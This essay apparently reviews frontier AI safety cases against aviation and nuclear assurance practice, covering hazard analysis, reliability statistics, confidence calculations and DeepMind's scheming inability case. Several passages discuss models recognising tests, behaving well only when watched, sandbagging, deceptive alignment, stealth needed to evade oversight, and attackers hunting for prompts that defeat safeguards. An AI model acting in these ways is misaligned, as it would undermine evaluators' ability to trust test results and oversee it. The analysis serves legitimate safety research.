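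The definitions of conventional and novel attacks leave a second gap, which Feakins and colleagues do not mention. Goemans and colleagues say that the two kinds of attack are opposites and so cover every possible attack, and that this claim needs no evidence. But they define a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities for methods that are currently unknown. If a security researcher demonstrates a new technique at a conference and no criminal has used it yet, an attack using it would fit neither definition, so the developer would neither test for it nor count it among the novel attacks to watch for. Like the allergy in the pump example, such an attack undercuts the step from the subclaims to the top claim. A reader can find this gap only because Goemans and colleagues wrote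 the claim down.

### Fixed standards and risk cases

Feakins and colleagues also say that AI researchers misuse the older literature. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards", fixed requirements like the aviation rule that a navigation system must locate an aircraft to within ten nautical miles. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case should change with its system, and that regulators adopted safety cases to give companies more flexibility than fixed rules allow.

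The wording of the recommendation gives the critics some grounds. Clymer and colleagues first say "where appropriate", but their fuller account says "to the greatest extent possible". But they want fixed standards as well as safety cases, with each standard linked to the argument for it. Their example is Anthropic's commitment to secure a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if its systems could survive and replicate on the internet. The argument is that a system is probably safe if it cannot replicate, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions well. Recording this argument lets people see when the standard no longer makes sense.

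Feakins and colleagues themselves call for standards like the car industry's safety integrity levels, which specify how much a system must reduce risk, so the two groups disagree less than the objection implies.

The dispute over "risk cases" is partly about terminology. Clymer and colleagues propose that a third-party team write a case against each system, and that reviewers read it alongside the developer's safety case, "putting AI systems 'on trial'". They cite Leveson and Haddon-Cave. Feakins and colleagues reply that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea.

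Feakins and colleagues are right about the history, but it has little bearing on the new proposal. Haddon-Cave wanted the same people to write the same document with a different attitude, whereas Clymer and colleagues want a separate team to write an opposing document. This is much closer to a counter-case, a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. The Ministry could reasonably reject Haddon-Cave's idea and still see merit in the new one. Feakins and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that the proposal lacks detail. Clymer and colleagues suggest several rounds of exchange, in-person deliberation like that of the US drug regulator's advisory committees, and public money for the opposing team, but they give these ideas only a few paragraphs.

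Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposed "national security safety case", which they say would surprise safety engineers, who have historically kept safety and security apart. That separation is hard to maintain for frontier AI, because the danger in the cyber template comes from a person who will look for a way around any safeguard the developer installs. A hazard log written for pumps or pipework does not cover deliberate evasion of this kind.

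### The missing hazard analysis

Before safety engineers argue that a system is safe, they log its hazards, assess and control the risk from each, and decide how much risk to accept. They repeat this cycle as the system changes. Feakins and colleagues say that AI safety cases do not sufficiently show this work, and so risk becoming "paper safety".

AI researchers know the methods. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and trace the consequences. In their version, the developer instead starts with outcomes to prevent, such as a model's weights leaving the server, then asks how AI systems could cause them, first separately and then by interacting. Goemans and colleagues suggest using FMEA or STPA to support the claim that a developer has identified every major kind of risk.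 But they place that claim outside the scope of their template, and they take their attack scenarios from earlier research and expert advice. Both papers recommend that developers look for hazards systematically, but neither reports results from doing so.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that emerging safety practices are often misaligned with established risk management or may undermine it. It also notes that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier models and suit narrower systems.

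The longer version of the York paper adds a complaint about harm thresholds. Clymer and colleagues count devastation as a catastrophe only above a set severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues give the example of goal misspecification, where a developer trains a system towards a goal that differs from what people wanted. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only once it threatens billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. They dropped this passage from the July version.

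As stated, the complaint conflates hazards with harms. Misspecified goals can be a hazard whether the resulting harm is large or small. Clymer and colleagues' kind of safety case covers only harms above a threshold, though they say that people could write others about harms such as bias. The threshold could still affect practice. A developer who must argue only that there will be no catastrophe has less reason to record a fault that has so far caused minor damage, even if it could cause far more in a stronger model.

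It is also fair to ask who decides what counts as catastrophic, because the figures vary even within a single paper. Buhl, Sett and colleagues give tens of thousands of deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, but the developer in their illustrative case sets the threshold at 1,000.

Feakins and colleagues also have trouble with extreme harms. Engineers usually assess risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. In the longer version, they note that the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would dominate the assessment. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem. It is hard to see how, since no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk. To apply ALARP, engineers would first have to put a finite value on the harm, which is the step in dispute.

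### From design to retirement

Through-life assurance covers a system from first design to retirement. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft, which is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions at every stage to reduce the chance of harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one part of the argument that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues say that in AI safety cases, developers mostly argue that a model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it at release.

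For a frontier model, through-life work would begin before training. Managers might consider the danger of a new design whose reasoning people cannot read, even if it performs better. Engineers might remove information about weapons from the training data, or change a later stage of training that seemed to encourage deception. The safety case would record these decisions and the reasons for them, and people would keep it up to date until the developer retired the model.

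This criticism of the early papers is mostly fair. Clymer and colleagues "specifically focus on deployment decisions", and Buhl, Sett and colleagues use deployment as their main example, though both mention that safety cases could also inform decisions about training. Clymer and colleagues include internal deployment, such as using a model to automate the company's own research, which can begin well before public release. They also want auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to revoke certification if the case no longer holds. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a comprehensive safety case covering every risk across a frontier model's lifecycle "does not seem feasible today".

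Later work goes further. In February 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues described a developer that updates its safety case throughout development, so that engineers can consult it when deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about robbing a bank. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) bases its argument partly on training AI systems to expose flaws in each other's answers.

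*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) at AISI, also covers steps during development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the treatment too brief. They object that Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. A careful organisation is arguably even more important for more capable systems, especially when nobody fully understands how they work.

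Feakins and colleagues also criticise the proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because it would split a process whose stages affect one another. This criticism is less persuasive, because they acknowledge that safety cases in other industries often contain separate analyses of components, and their own example treats development, deployment and post-deployment separately. The split does no harm if someone checks how a decision at one stage affects the next.

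How much a developer loses by starting late depends on the argument it wants to make. If a model cannot help with a cyberattack, good enough tests could show that, and it hardly matters how the developer trained it. For a trustworthiness argument, the developer has to show that a model capable of harm won't do any, including in situations the tests did not cover. A model that had learned to behave well only when watched could pass those tests, so the developer would also need evidence about what the training rewarded. The through-life objection will therefore carry more weight as developers stop being able to make inability arguments.

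The narrow focus on release may already have misled others. The Ministry of Defence keeps reassessing equipment until it leaves service, but Feakins and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Dillon Bowen and colleagues took the Ministry's standards to mean that evaluators need only confirm one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues think Bowen's group may have got this impression from the AI literature, though they have no direct evidence.

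Older industries often fall short as well. Hawkins, also at York, lists "after-the-fact assurance" among the common faults of safety cases in general.

### The York group's own example

Feakins and colleagues offer an example in GSN of how to do better. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Beneath it they argue over a list of hazardous events and develop two of them:

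- Deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others.
- Hazardous output about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

For each event, they claim that the developer has sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Filtering the training data is one control on CBRN output during development. Once the model is in use, access rules limit what unverified users can obtain, and the developer monitors for dangerous output that gets through. This layout prompts a developer to say what it did at each stage, which the cyber template does not.

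The example is still a template. Of its ten items of evidence, eight contain an "X" where a result should be, such as an "X%" fall in harmful CBRN outputs after filtering. The list of hazardous events ends in "etc", and the diagram offers two definitions of deceptive alignment without choosing between them. Feakins and colleagues mark the unfinished parts with GSN's symbols for elements still to be filled in. They took the two hazards from existing AI sketches, not from a hazard analysis of a particular system. Their top goal also covers only catastrophic harm, a restriction they question in Clymer and colleagues' work.

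Filling in the blanks would not complete the argument either. If the previous model answered 40 out of 100 dangerous requests and filtering halved that number, the new model would still answer 20. The goal above this evidence is that the controls are "sufficient", but the diagram does not specify how large a reduction would be enough. This is the gap they found in C2.2 between a piece of evidence and the claim it has to support.

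They also sketch how a developer might reduce CBRN risk. The developer finds dangerous information in the training data that it cannot completely remove, so it trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers. Because this is imperfect, it adds deliberative alignment, a method that trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Finally, the person responsible for the risk may accept that training on human feedback makes the model more sycophantic. But the residual risk here is that the model still gives someone dangerous information despite these measures, whereas sycophancy is a side effect. They neither estimate this residual risk nor say who accepts it.

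This suggests that methods from older industries will not produce a finished safety case by themselves, because someone still has to supply the measurements and justify the thresholds. It does not refute the criticism of other people's papers.

### What the AI researchers say they were doing

The researchers under criticism can reply that they never meant to produce finished safety cases. Clymer and colleagues set out to investigate how developers could justify safety in future. Buhl, Sett and colleagues present their sketch only to show what a safety case might look like, and say that the methodology needs more research before anyone can establish best practice.

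Hilton and colleagues published a list of open problems, which AISI summarised in February 2025. Researchers did not yet know how to state the top claim, which notation worked best, how to measure confidence in an argument, or how far an argument for one system would apply to another. They were also unsure how much to rely on capability tests, partly because a future model might deliberately underperform. AISI concluded that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases", and hoped to solve many of these problems by writing sketches and templates.

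On this view, a sketch is useful because it exposes gaps. AISI says writing out the cyber argument made specific disagreements easier to find, and that feedback on the paper had already revealed many of them. Bloomfield was among those who gave feedback. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a researcher describes using the same approach to plan a research programme. The team breaks a safety case into the assumptions it needs, then works out which require experiments or new methods.

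The history of C2.2 supports this reply. Feakins and colleagues could identify the fault because Goemans and colleagues had numbered the claim and listed the evidence beneath it. A general assurance that the developer monitors for new threats would have been much harder to criticise.

However, AISI has sometimes claimed more for its work. In November 2024 it said the cyber template "shows that it's possible to write safety cases for current systems". It also called the template "a good and indicative argument" that systems with low enough capabilities were not capable enough to be unacceptably unsafe. Although AISI said a full safety case would need more, a reader could fairly take these statements as a claim about the safety of real models. On that reading, C2.2 needs a proper argument.

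Others have also put the early papers to more serious use. According to Feakins and colleagues, two influential documents, the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, rely on papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues to define safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their frameworks. A company that needs to justify a release can copy the structure of a sketch even if its author called it illustrative.

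Feakins and colleagues concede that the evaluation methods show "significant rigour", and they do not think that AI researchers aim to produce documents that merely confirm a decision. They criticise how researchers connect the tests to a conclusion about safety. In the cyber template, the hacking tests all support the claim about conventional attacks. A developer could double the number of tests and run each one perfectly, and still have no evidence of how quickly a novel attack would do harm.

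## How much evidence nuclear and aviation practice would demand

A developer could fix every structural fault in its safety argument and still have too little evidence. Safety-critical industries decide how much evidence is enough based on how bad a failure would be. For a protective function that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often the function may fail when needed. The limit is one failure in ten demands at SIL 1 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

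Aviation's best-known target is much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give it as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even at that rate, they say, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

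The target, as they quote it, excludes software faults, which aviation handles through a development standard, DO-178C. The standard sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) count 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical software, and 26 for Level D. Much of the work is checking requirements, specifications and code against one another. An assessor who approves Level A software has therefore seen extensive evidence about how engineers built it, but no direct measurement of how often it will fail.

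### What testing can show

The reason for relying on the development process is that nobody can test for long enough. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen *n* successes and no failures want to know the highest value of *p* that is still believable. By convention, they take the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

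(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, testers would therefore need about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli calculate an even longer time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target is ten times stricter, at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

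Testing is more useful at lower levels of reliability. The table applies the same formula to the SIL bands listed in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025).

| Level | Chance of failing on demand | Failure-free trials needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
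| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

An AI developer could use this kind of evidence for a safeguard with a narrow job. To show that a filter misses fewer than one dangerous request in 100, the developer would need to test it on about 300 realistic requests and find that it caught them all. If the filter missed one, the developer would need about 470. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the standard that defines SILs, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

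The method does not work even if testers fix bugs as they find them. They tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

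A target of one catastrophe in a billion hours suits aircraft because there are only thousands of them. A developer can test a language model faster by running many copies, and a million copies would complete three billion hours in about four months. But if a million copies then went into service, that rate would produce a catastrophe about every six weeks.

Running more copies of a model does not shorten the time needed to gather evidence when a risk threshold covers everything the model does in the world, because all the copies belong to the same deployment. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Buhl, Sett and colleagues would need about 30 million years of deployment without incident to show from that record alone that it met its limit of one in ten million per year.

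Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the aviation figure in about 16 months. A safeguard against very rare requests might qualify. However, someone must also check whether each response was right, which often takes longer than running the test. Checking a model's advice on making a pathogen could take an expert several hours or even require a laboratory.

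### Independent tests in realistic conditions

The formula assumes that every trial adds new information. Suppose a developer writes 100 dangerous requests and has software produce 100 versions of each. If the model always treats the versions of a request alike, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100. The developer can then rule out failure rates above 3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent tests would support. Real prompts probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully redundant, and nobody can tell where just by counting them.

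Statisticians have methods for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, considers every probability distribution that fits them, and accepts the most pessimistic result. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extends these methods to predict how likely software is to run without failing. Such methods can stop a developer from claiming too much, but they don't provide the missing evidence.

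The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so engineers must run it for a long time after a fix before they can trust it again. AI developers often respond to a failed test by training the model further. This can change its behaviour on unrelated requests, so the earlier successes become weaker evidence of its reliability.

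Test conditions must also match conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini say that testers have to choose inputs that are statistically representative of real operation, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. An autopilot's task is fairly stable, and engineers can record its sensor inputs on ordinary flights. People keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model and connecting it to new tools, so a representative sample soon goes out of date.

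Attackers make the mismatch worse because they do not choose inputs at random. If one prompt in a million defeats a safeguard, a random test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker can search for that prompt, use it repeatedly and share it with others, so the failure rate on random prompts is a poor measure of the danger. Testers who imitate attackers get closer to real conditions, but they cannot use the 3/*n* formula because their prompts are not a random sample.

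A frontier model may also be able to recognise a test, which an autopilot cannot do. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The problem was worse in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The news outlet Transformer reported that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrote out less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so it may have recognised more tests than it mentioned.

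Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI made a similar point in a 9 September change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A clean result is consistent with the models behaving just as well when nobody is testing them, or worse. More tests of the same kind would not settle which, because even a million successes would only show how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. In a safety case, a trustworthiness argument therefore loses most of its support, because it relies on the model's conduct outside tests. An inability argument is weakened only if the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

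### How aviation fills the gap

Aviation regulators approve new aircraft after a few thousand test flights at most, so they must be relying on something else. Rushby and colleagues offer an explanation. They suggest that the work required by DO-178C gives assessors confidence that the software contains no fault at all of the kind that could cause a catastrophe. Such software will never fail in that way, however long it flies. The chance of surviving *n* flights is therefore:

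P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights, *n*, grows, but the first does not depend on *n*. If assessors are 99% confident that the software has no such fault, they can be at least 99% confident that it will not fail during the fleet's lifetime.

Failure-free flights add to this confidence because they make it less likely that the software has a fault that often causes failures. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the mathematics that Rushby and colleagues use to combine the two kinds of evidence. Nobody knows how often faulty software would fail (*p*), so the method uses the value of *p* that gives the worst prediction.

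Prior confidence makes a large difference. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. If assessors begin 90% confident that the software is fault-free, the worst-case chance of lasting another 1,000 hours rises to about 97%, and the chance of lasting ten times as long is still about 93%.

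Ten times as long is not enough for an airliner type, whose fleet may make a hundred million flights or more. Rushby and colleagues answer with what they call "bootstrapping". At the start, regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the type's whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the extra flights support a prediction about the next six months, when the fleet will be larger.

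They offered this as a hypothesis and proposed experiments to test it, such as asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail. The hypothesis explains how regulators could reasonably approve software that nobody has tested for a billion hours, but it does not show that DO-178C justifies 99% confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. The accidents came from earlier mistakes, usually in the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger the flight-control software. So even very good evidence that software meets its requirements does not guarantee that the aircraft is safe.

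AI developers have no obvious source of similar prior confidence. Engineers can trace a line of flight software back to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this for the weights of a language model. Rushby and colleagues also say that faults found in the final checks on flight software would cast serious doubt on how it was developed. Testers routinely find faults in AI models, and developers treat this as normal.

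The closest equivalent in AI is an inability argument. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, it doesn't matter how many people ask it to, just as the number of flights doesn't matter if software is fault-free. A developer that was 90% confident of this could release the model to a small group first and expand access as the evidence grew. But evidence from one model does not automatically carry over to the next, which may have new abilities. This bootstrapping also works only if the developer can detect failures. If a user acted on the model's advice in secret, the developer would wrongly record that use as safe.

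A developer might instead point to its record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no other reason to trust it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten models without a catastrophe, that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next model will cause one. The real chance could be much lower, but the record alone is not enough evidence of that. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is why engineers in older industries prefer to change as little as possible between designs.

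### Bloomfield and Rushby's four questions

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby use the practice of older industries to examine AI developers' safety frameworks. They begin with what counts as the system. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the hazards lie in what the software controls. A developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of the places people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that developers respond by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. They would include both the model's untrained public users and the service that delivers it, since a faulty update can do damage everywhere at once. They recommend that developers analyse some representative uses in detail, as well as the worst cases.

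Bloomfield and Rushby then ask how good the system has to be, which is for society to decide, and its answers vary. They cite a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. They object that the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit concentrate on malicious users of powerful future systems, and that nobody explained how those dangers were selected. Mediocre AI could also do serious harm, for example by eroding trust in institutions, and a minor risk can become intolerable when millions of people face it. This is a fair objection to the frameworks as a whole, but not to a safety case that openly covers only one kind of catastrophe.

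Bloomfield and Rushby say that development methods must change when failure would be more serious, because engineers cannot make an ordinary system fit for critical use just by trying harder. One such method is to add a guard, a simple component that checks the main one and can stop it. For example, operators can keep a reactor safe by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without tracking everything in its core. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such designs in the corporate and national frameworks they examined. The usual remedy, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse", was to adjust the model itself.

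Guards are harder to build for a language model, because no simple sensor can detect whether a page of chemistry would help someone poison people. Developers can use a second model as the guard, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for every team. If a model and its guard each miss one dangerous request in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. If the guard instead misses half of the dangerous requests that get past the model, both will miss one in 200.

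Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much people should trust the system, which requires an assessor to judge both how safe it is and how confident to be in that judgement. They say that random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, give "very low confidence", because AI lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful". The cyber template has this problem because testers can measure how a model does on hacking puzzles, but there is no accepted theory of how well those scores predict attacks on a real network.

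Bloomfield and Rushby do not measure how low the confidence is, and they rely heavily on their experience with other systems. They also accept that traditional methods are difficult to apply to general-purpose models. Their point about theory is still the most important of the four, because with a good theory, a few hundred tests could support a much stronger conclusion. For example, engineers can use theory to predict how a wing will bend without testing thousands of aircraft.

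### Who sets the threshold

Khlaaf and Myers West focus on an earlier step, deciding how much risk people will accept. Until that is decided, nobody can show that a system is safe enough. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and representatives of the public should decide which are acceptable.

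Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision and use the fear of losing an arms race with China to justify weaker standards. They write mainly about military uses of AI, where an unreliable model might help select targets. They give the example of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which described a robustness target "based on a safety case". This is backwards, because a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody has already set. A developer that derives the target from its own case can choose one it knows it will meet.

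Safety engineers also criticise AI companies for claiming that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be. No amount of testing could confirm or refute such a claim. By contrast, when the claim is that a shutdown system meets safety integrity level (SIL) 3, an assessor knows what failure rate the evidence has to support.

The charge that AI thresholds are weaker than established ones is harder to prove, because thresholds without numbers cannot be compared. The numbers researchers have proposed are not always lax. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in 300 chance per year of a catastrophic failure from a single critical system. The threshold proposed by Buhl, Sett and colleagues is about 30,000 times stricter, although it concerns a worse event. Clymer and colleagues' example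 of 0.1% is much closer to the aviation figure, but it covers harms that could be far greater than a plane crash. These AI figures are researchers' illustrations, and no public body has adopted them. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about who sets the thresholds would still apply if every company chose a strict number.

### Putting a number on confidence

A threshold is of limited use unless people also know how much to trust the claim that a model meets it. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million per year. If the developer is wrong, the chance might be one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in 20,000, 500 times higher than the developer claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is mistaken.

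*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to calculate such confidence for a small part of the cyber template, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues divide this into three claims supported by evidence: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and engineers withdraw the model within one more. They add four side-claims stating that the steps in the reasoning hold.

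To combine these seven items, they use two methods from Assurance 2.0. One multiplies the probabilities, assuming the items are independent. The other adds up the doubts to give the lowest confidence the argument could justify. With illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, and some doubt about the side-claims, the first method gives about 20% confidence and the second gives zero.

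Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven items, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. By the same calculation, a full safety case with 100 items would need about 99.95% confidence in each. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events.

The result partly reflects the method, which treats every item as essential. A developer who states one more assumption will therefore score lower than one who leaves it unstated. Two independent arguments for the same claim could raise confidence, but the simple calculation does not account for this. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also had language models simulate a panel of experts to estimate how likely various defeaters were. Repeating the procedure can test whether these estimates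 are consistent, but not whether they are accurate.

NASA researchers had already found reasons to distrust this kind of calculation. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve proposals, including methods that represent the argument as a network of probabilities. The proposals usually included a worked example with a plausible answer, but only two came with any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed them slightly or tried extreme cases, and found cases with implausible results for nine of the twelve.

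Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before they help decide whether a critical system enters service. They did not test the Assurance 2.0 calculations, which came later, but Barrett and colleagues also offer a worked example without comparing its results with real outcomes. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise caution with absolute figures and recommend the calculations mainly for less critical systems. A developer can still use the calculations to find the weakest part of its case. In the example, the weakest part is the 60% confidence in detecting a new attack within a day, and improving the shutdown procedure could not raise the total above 60%.

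## Whether AI safety cases have been tested against defeaters

AI researchers often list defeaters to their own safety cases. Engineers who use Assurance 2.0 object that nobody requires the researchers to resolve these doubts, and that listing them doesn't change the conclusion. For example, Goemans and colleagues noted that a novel cyberattack might do harm faster than monitoring could catch it, but they did not answer the point.

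Google DeepMind's 2025 argument about scheming is a fuller test of this objection. It concerns a deployed model, DeepMind itself listed many of the doubts about the argument, and an outside team later checked it claim by claim.

### What Assurance 2.0 requires

Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists three perspectives from which Assurance 2.0 users examine a case: positive (why the claims should be true), negative (what might make them false) and residual doubts (which doubts are left).

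The negative perspective draws on eliminative argumentation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that people using this approach become more confident in a claim by progressively removing the reasons to doubt it.

One defeater DeepMind raised is that a model might act faster than people can check its work.

- **Defeated.** The authors show that the doubt is mistaken, or they change the system or the claim so that it no longer applies. If every change the model made had to wait for a person's approval, speed alone would not let it escape review.
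- **Accepted as a residual doubt.** The authors cannot remove the doubt, but they assess the risk, tell the people making the decision, and someone accepts it. They might estimate that the model could cause at most an hour's outage before staff stopped it.
- **Fatal.** The doubt is credible and could change the conclusion, and the authors can neither answer it nor justify accepting the risk. They then have to narrow the conclusion or give it up.

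Resolving a defeater usually changes the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how engineers add new claims and evidence to the structure as they address each doubt. If engineers list ten defeaters and the safety case still looks the same, they probably have not dealt with them.

The number of defeaters in a safety case is a poor guide to how thoroughly anyone searched for them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which can make a safety case look more rigorous than it is. The paper proposes recording why each defeater was included or dismissed, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how serious the defeater is. Reviewers can then check whether each dismissal was justified.

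*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* sorts residual doubts into four categories. Three come from Bloomfield and Rushby: doubts about the logic, doubts about the evidence, and "interior" doubts about steps that are logically valid but do not fit the way people will use the system. The paper adds a fourth for doubts about the outside world, which the developer cannot control. An argument about a model that only answers questions might be logical and still fail once somebody connects the model to a company's servers.

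### DeepMind's argument about scheming

The account of the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, can be put in three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

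Stealth is the ability to act without the people in charge noticing. In DeepMind's account, situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and the setting a model is running in, using those facts to get things done, and seeking out new facts. The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so the dispute is over whether those steps are true.

DeepMind supported the first step partly by comparing models with employees. It said oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do either.

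This makes the argument depend on more than the model's inability, despite its name. If the company halved the time it spent checking code, the same model would need less stealth to do harm. The reviewers noticed on their first reading that the discussion of oversight belonged to a control argument.

For the second step, DeepMind ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tasks and failed the awareness tasks. DeepMind expected the safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months.

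It also listed reasons why the argument might be wrong:

- A model might have some other superhuman skill, such as coding, that lets it do harm without triggering oversight.
- It might act too fast for people, or have many more opportunities than an employee.
- People might check AI work less carefully than human work, because there is so much of it or because checking costs money.
- The tests might be too hard or too specialised to show what the model could do elsewhere.
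- The model might have failed because testers did not bring out its full ability, or because it was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly.
- DeepMind had tested very few people for comparison, and their results were noisy.

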